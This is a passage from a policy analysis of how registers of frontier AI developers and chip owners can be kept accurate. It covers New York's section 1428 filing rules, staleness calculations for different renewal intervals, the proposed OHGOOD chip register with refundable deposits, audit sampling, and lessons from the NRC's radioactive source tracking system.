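| Crossing a threshold | Whether the entry should exist at all | Possibly nobody |

When chips are sold, both the seller and the buyer need to correct their entries. If only the seller reports a sale of 10,000 chips, the register omits them, and if only the buyer reports it, the register counts them twice.

Thresholds are harder to police, because there may be no second party to report a change. Companies can also drop below a threshold. New York uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earned $600 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028 stops being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Section 1428 doesn't require the developer to tell the office, and it gives the office no procedure for removing the entry.

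### Filing on each event or at fixed intervals

A rule that requires companies to file after each event can keep a register almost perfectly up to date, but only if they notice the events and act on them. When a company files nothing, the office can't tell whether nothing has changed or the company has forgotten to file. If a company misses a change once, the register may never record it.

If companies renew their entries at fixed intervals, an entry can be wrong for almost a whole interval, but the office knows when each renewal is due and can follow up with late companies.

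The New York State Senate's text of section 1428 combines event filings with periodic renewal but doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that event filings should correct most errors quickly, while the renewal ensures that a change the company overlooked goes unrecorded for two years at most.

The event rule, however, sets no number of days for filing after a change and doesn't define "material". A new investor with 10% of a private developer surely counts, but a new third contact person may not.

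It is also unclear what happens to a developer whose statement was true when filed but is now out of date. The daily fine covers developers that submit false information or fail to correct it, and this developer could argue it never submitted anything false. But section 1428 also bars large developers from operating without a "current" statement, and a statement overdue for renewal is arguably not current. On that reading, the developer is in the same position as one that never filed.

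### How quickly a register ages

Suppose entries change at a steady rate of r a year. The chance that an entry is still true t years after filing is then e^(−rt). Averaging over the T years between one filing and the next gives the share of entries that are out of date at a typical moment:

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

At r = 0.3, about 26% of entries change at least once within a year. That rate isn't extreme, since an entry with six facts would reach it if each fact changed at a rate of 5% a year.

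| Time between renewals | Average stale share at r = 0.3 | Stale share just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 25% | 45% |
| One year | 14% | 26% |
| Six months | 7% | 14% |
| Three months | 4% | 7% |

The formula assumes that nobody reports changes between renewals and that every renewal is accurate. The 25% is therefore the average stale share under New York's two-year renewal alone, not a forecast. If developers promptly reported four out of five changes, unreported changes would occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and the average stale share would fall to about 6%, slightly lower than with six-month renewals and no reports in between.

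Under event filing without any renewal, errors build up if owners leave some changes unreported. If owners never reported one change in ten, about 14% of entries would be out of date after five years and 26% after ten. If they reported every change after exactly seven days, only about 0.6% would be out of date at any time.

The accuracy of New York's list would also rise and fall around its average. Most large developers will first register at about the same time, so most of their renewals will fall due around the start of 2029. On the assumptions in the table, the list would be least accurate in the weeks before that. DIGIT could avoid this by asking half of the developers to make their first renewal after one year.

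Nobody has measured r for a register of AI developers or compute owners. Removals from Russia's register of cryptocurrency miners imply a rate of almost 0.4 a year from departures alone. That is probably too high for AI developers, though AI companies often raise money and rearrange their compute contracts.

A shorter entry goes out of date more slowly. If it held two facts instead of six, each changing at 5% a year, the average share of stale entries under two-yearly renewal would be 9% instead of 25%. This is a good argument for the minimal register that McKernon and colleagues want. Their proposed entry is still much longer than New York's, but they would make it easier to maintain by grouping models into families and letting developers update only the most capable ones.

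New York could get most of the benefit of frequent renewal with almost no extra work. Large developers already have to send DIGIT their risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review guide. If the office also asked in that filing whether anything in the disclosure statement had changed, the average stale share in the example would fall from 25% to 4%.

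### Following each chip

A company's name and owners may stay the same for years, but its chips can change hands in many small batches. A proposal for an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, sets out rules for keeping track of them:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and sends it to the register.
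2. When someone sells a chip, the buyer confirms the transfer, preferably along with the seller, within about seven days.
3. A cloud company reports a rental within about seven days of its start, and later reports any change to the end date.
4. The owner reports chips that it has destroyed, damaged beyond use or lost, and chips that thieves have taken. A large loss may lead to an investigation.

OHGOOD would check each company's identity, including its real owners, when the company opens an account, so that it needn't repeat the check for every sale.

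The buyer's confirmation is essential because a seller could otherwise escape responsibility for chips by naming a company that never received them. A buyer can also prove that it has a chip by making the chip sign a message, whereas a seller can't prove that it no longer has one. But a reseller can't reasonably unpack and install thousands of chips just to get their signatures. It may therefore confirm receipt only by ticking a box, which a dishonest reseller could do for chips that went elsewhere.

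Seven days is a fairly short reporting delay for a sale but a long one for a rental. The 30,000 chips can perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a week, which is below the EU's threshold for models. A cluster 50% larger could cross it before anyone had to report the rental.

Chips sold in small quantities would come off the register, since recording every gamer's graphics card would be expensive and intrude on privacy. The retailer would keep an order number in case the card was later found in an AI cluster. If a large owner then bought up such cards, it would have to register them again. This exemption is sensible for a few cards at a time, but it creates an obvious loophole for removing chips from the register, so the proposal calls for audits of retailers that sell large quantities.

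### What a deposit would add

To give owners a reason to keep entries accurate, OHGOOD's designers suggest a refundable deposit of about 5% of each chip's price. The chipmaker would pay it at manufacture, and whoever owned the chip would get it back in, for example, five equal yearly payments. If a random check found the registration was wrong, the owner would forfeit part of the deposit.

For a chip that costs $40,000, the deposit is $2,000 and each payment is $400. Deposits on the 30,000 chips would total $60 million, so the subsidiary would receive $12 million a year. A buyer who failed to register would miss these payments, which is a much stronger incentive to register than New York's fine of $365,000 a year. Officials could also use unclaimed deposits to identify which chips to look for and who last had them. The scheme needs cooperation only from the few companies that make AI chips.

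Honest owners would pay something too, because their money would be tied up. At 5% interest, a $2,000 deposit repaid over five years would cost about $270 per chip, or $8 million for the cluster. The chipmaker would probably add that to the price.

The scheme's main weakness is that a seller and a secret buyer can share the deposit. Suppose the subsidiary sells chips after two payments, when $1,200 of each deposit remains. It can stay on the register, keep collecting the payments and reduce the price by $1,200. No deposit goes unclaimed and the register shows nothing unusual, so only a check on the chips would reveal that they were gone.

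Such checks would work well against large secret sales. If 10,000 of the 30,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked ten at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one missing chip. But the penalty must apply to the whole batch, because forfeiting a single deposit of $2,000 would hardly affect the subsidiary, while forfeiting 10,000 at $1,200 each would cost it $12 million.

Even a deposit may not deter smugglers, because any buyer willing to pay more than 5% above the normal price would cover all of it. The incentive also weakens as the chips age, and it disappears after five years even if they are still useful for training. Chips already sold would have no deposit unless the scheme charged their current owners.

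If the register refunded the rest of the deposit as soon as an owner reported a chip destroyed, some owners would sell chips and report them destroyed. If it kept the money, owners would have a reason to leave destroyed chips on the list. It would probably be better to continue the yearly payments, but only with proof of destruction from a recycler the register has approved.

### How many entries to check

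If 5% of entries are wrong, one random check has a 95% chance of finding no errors, and n checks have a 0.95ⁿ chance. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the register, as long as it has many more than 59 entries. An official would need about as many checks for the EU's estimated 2,199 data centres as for a register ten times as long. Checking all 2,199 would be a huge job, since some of the facts require a visit. If the register lists only a dozen frontier developers, an official can check every entry, and probably in more depth.

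Measuring the error rate takes more checks than finding an error. If three of the 59 entries checked are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take about 460 checks.

Random checks can also expose very poor records quickly. In an unannounced audit of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inspectors found errors in 38–44% of the database records for lower-value property at its headquarters, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting*. The firearms records particularly concerned them. If 40% of records contain errors, six random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

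Officials should also sample chips in a building and look them up in the register to find any that have no entry. When they sample entries, one that covers 30,000 chips should have a much higher chance of selection than one that covers 300.

### The yearly count of radioactive sources

The NRC also runs the closest existing model for a register of individual chips, the National Source Tracking System. It tracks sealed capsules of dangerous radioactive material, called sources, that hospitals, factories and laboratories use. Each source normally has a serial number, and only licensed companies and institutions may hold sources.

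The system requires both a report of each transaction and a fixed yearly check. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, requires a licence holder to report by the end of the next business day whenever it makes, sends, receives, dismantles or disposes of a source. The sender gives the recipient's licence number and the expected arrival date, and the recipient reports the sender's details and the actual date, so officials can see when a source has left one site but not reached the other. Anyone who discovers an error or a missed report has five business days to correct it.

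Every January, each licence holder also has to reconcile its records with the system's. NRC's *NSTS Annual Inventory Reconciliation* describes the steps:

1. The licence holder obtains the system's list of the sources it should have.
2. It compares the list with the sources it actually has.
3. It corrects any differences, for example by filing a report for a sale it forgot.
4. It confirms by 31 January that the list is right.

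The order of the last two steps matters because nobody can properly confirm a list that still contains known errors. Online users confirm by typing a name and a date and pressing a button, so a careless user could confirm the list without counting anything, and a thief could confirm a false one. The yearly count is good at catching forgotten paperwork but much weaker against deliberate concealment, which takes an inspector to detect.

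The paperwork is light. PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*, a summary of an official notice, puts the burden at 2,181 hours a year for 977 licence holders, or a little over two hours each. The Commerce Department's proposed rule for AI companies would have taken about 330 hours per company, assuming 15 companies qualified. A chip owner could probably use software for most of a yearly count, because working chips can report their own identifiers, but someone would still have to find any that didn't respond.

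### What the auditors found

In 2006, before the tracking system opened, the NRC's inspector general warned that the analysis behind the system's design relied on unreliable data from an interim database, as Nextgov's *IG* (2006) reported. A catch-all register of compute owners would face the same risk.

The system opened in December 2008. By the time of the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010), about 1,300 licence holders were using it and staff were processing about 200 transactions a day. The auditors concluded that it met its basic requirements, but found that data on transfers were late and sometimes inaccurate, mainly because of how reports arrived and because staff uploaded them by hand.

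The security requirements had probably made this worse. To file online, a user had to apply, sign an identity declaration in front of a notary, and install a smart card and reader. Most users hadn't fully adopted the technology, and the NRC was paying to enter data for those who filed by other means, such as fax and post. An AI register needs strong security too, but if logging in is too difficult, companies will file late or on paper. With only a few dozen developers, an office could set up each account in person.

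The next-day rule doesn't capture every transaction either. In December 2016, the NRC asked licence holders to send in any missing transactions before the January count (*National Source Tracking System*, 2016), which suggests that some routinely forgot to report them.

A newer audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Web-Based Licensing System* (2025), covers a separate database of licences, which feeds information to the tracking system. It found that the database broadly worked as designed but that its licensing and inspection sections didn't contain good-quality data. In two other sections, users couldn't edit some licensing information. The database also logged staff out after 20 minutes without activity, even if they were reading a licence in another window, and they had to close their whole browser to get back in. The NRC had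 approved a longer limit in 2016 but lost it when moving the database to a new security plan.

These audits show that rules alone don't keep a register accurate. The NRC has clear deadlines, serial numbers and licence holders who can lose their licences, but its auditors still found late and inaccurate data. None of the audits shows that the yearly count fails.

### Corrections and reports from outsiders

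A company that finds its own mistake may say nothing and hope that no inspector comes if reporting it could mean losing its deposit or paying a daily fine. New York's daily fine applies to failing to correct false information, which encourages quick correction, but the statute also allows a penalty for submitting false information. DIGIT could announce that it won't penalise honest mistakes that a developer corrects within, for instance, five business days of finding them.

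Other people will often notice an error first. The host knows when the subsidiary's chips leave the building, and a former investor knows that it has sold its shares. New York has no obvious channel for such reports. The public can use a form to report safety incidents, but it must ask for the date of the incident and why it qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so it doesn't suit someone who knows only that a developer's listed owner is wrong.

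The office could add a second form for reporting errors in the register. It should ask the company about each report rather than correct the entry directly, because a rival might send false reports or an ex-employee might be mistaken. The company would have a deadline to confirm or change the entry, and the office would mark it as disputed in the meantime.

All of this depends on correct contact details. The NRC sends a source list only to the contact it has on file, so if that person has left, the licence holder may never get the list it is supposed to check. New York reduces this risk by requiring three contacts for each developer. DIGIT could test these contacts with little effort by sending each one a message every quarter.

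### Sharing between states

From January 2027, New York, California and Illinois will all have rules for frontier developers. The Paypers notes that the rules overlap but differ. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois also requires independent audits.

The states could use one another's files to find mistakes. Because their thresholds match, a company that sends risk summaries to California but doesn't appear on New York's list either isn't active in New York or should be on the list. DIGIT would need only a list of names from California to see which companies to ask.

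*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal is about reports, but the same secure platform could also carry register entries. This would suit New York especially well because DIGIT is part of the state's financial regulator.

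Sharing register data can get messy when authorities use different systems, as in US nuclear licensing. The NRC oversees only about 2,000 of the more than 18,000 US licences for radioactive material, and 39 states oversee the rest. Thirteen of those states use versions of the NRC's licensing system and six are moving to it, according to the 2025 audit. The other 20 keep their own databases. McKernon and colleagues want national AI registers that can exchange data under common international standards. Agreeing on those standards is much easier before each government has built its own system.

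Sharing can also spread errors. If Illinois copies the wrong owner's name from New York, an official who finds that name in both files may take the match as confirmation. Each record should show where the information came from and when the company last confirmed it. The office that corrects an entry should notify everyone who has copied it.

### Who should see what

OHGOOD's designers would make the whole chip register public by default. They argue that openness leaves fewer places to hide dangerous uses of chips, helps researchers, builds trust, and removes the need to guard the information. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Their alternatives are to give access only to governments, or also to researchers whom a review panel has approved.

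The reactor comparison is weak, because a reactor is hard to hide and a spy would learn little from its address. A chip register would reveal how many chips each company has, where they are and who is renting them. McKernon and colleagues would keep a model register "pragmatically confidential and secure".

Different people need different parts of a register. New York will publish developers' names, and adding the date each company last confirmed its entry would show the public which entries might be out of date. Other regulators also need the owners and contacts. Only inspectors need chip serial numbers and exact locations.

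An office also has to limit what its own employees can see. In 2010 the NRC's auditors found that some staff could see more of the tracking system than their jobs required, because the commission had no procedure for matching access to roles. The auditors found no evidence of an internal breach. An office that registers frontier compute should set these limits before it accepts its first filing.
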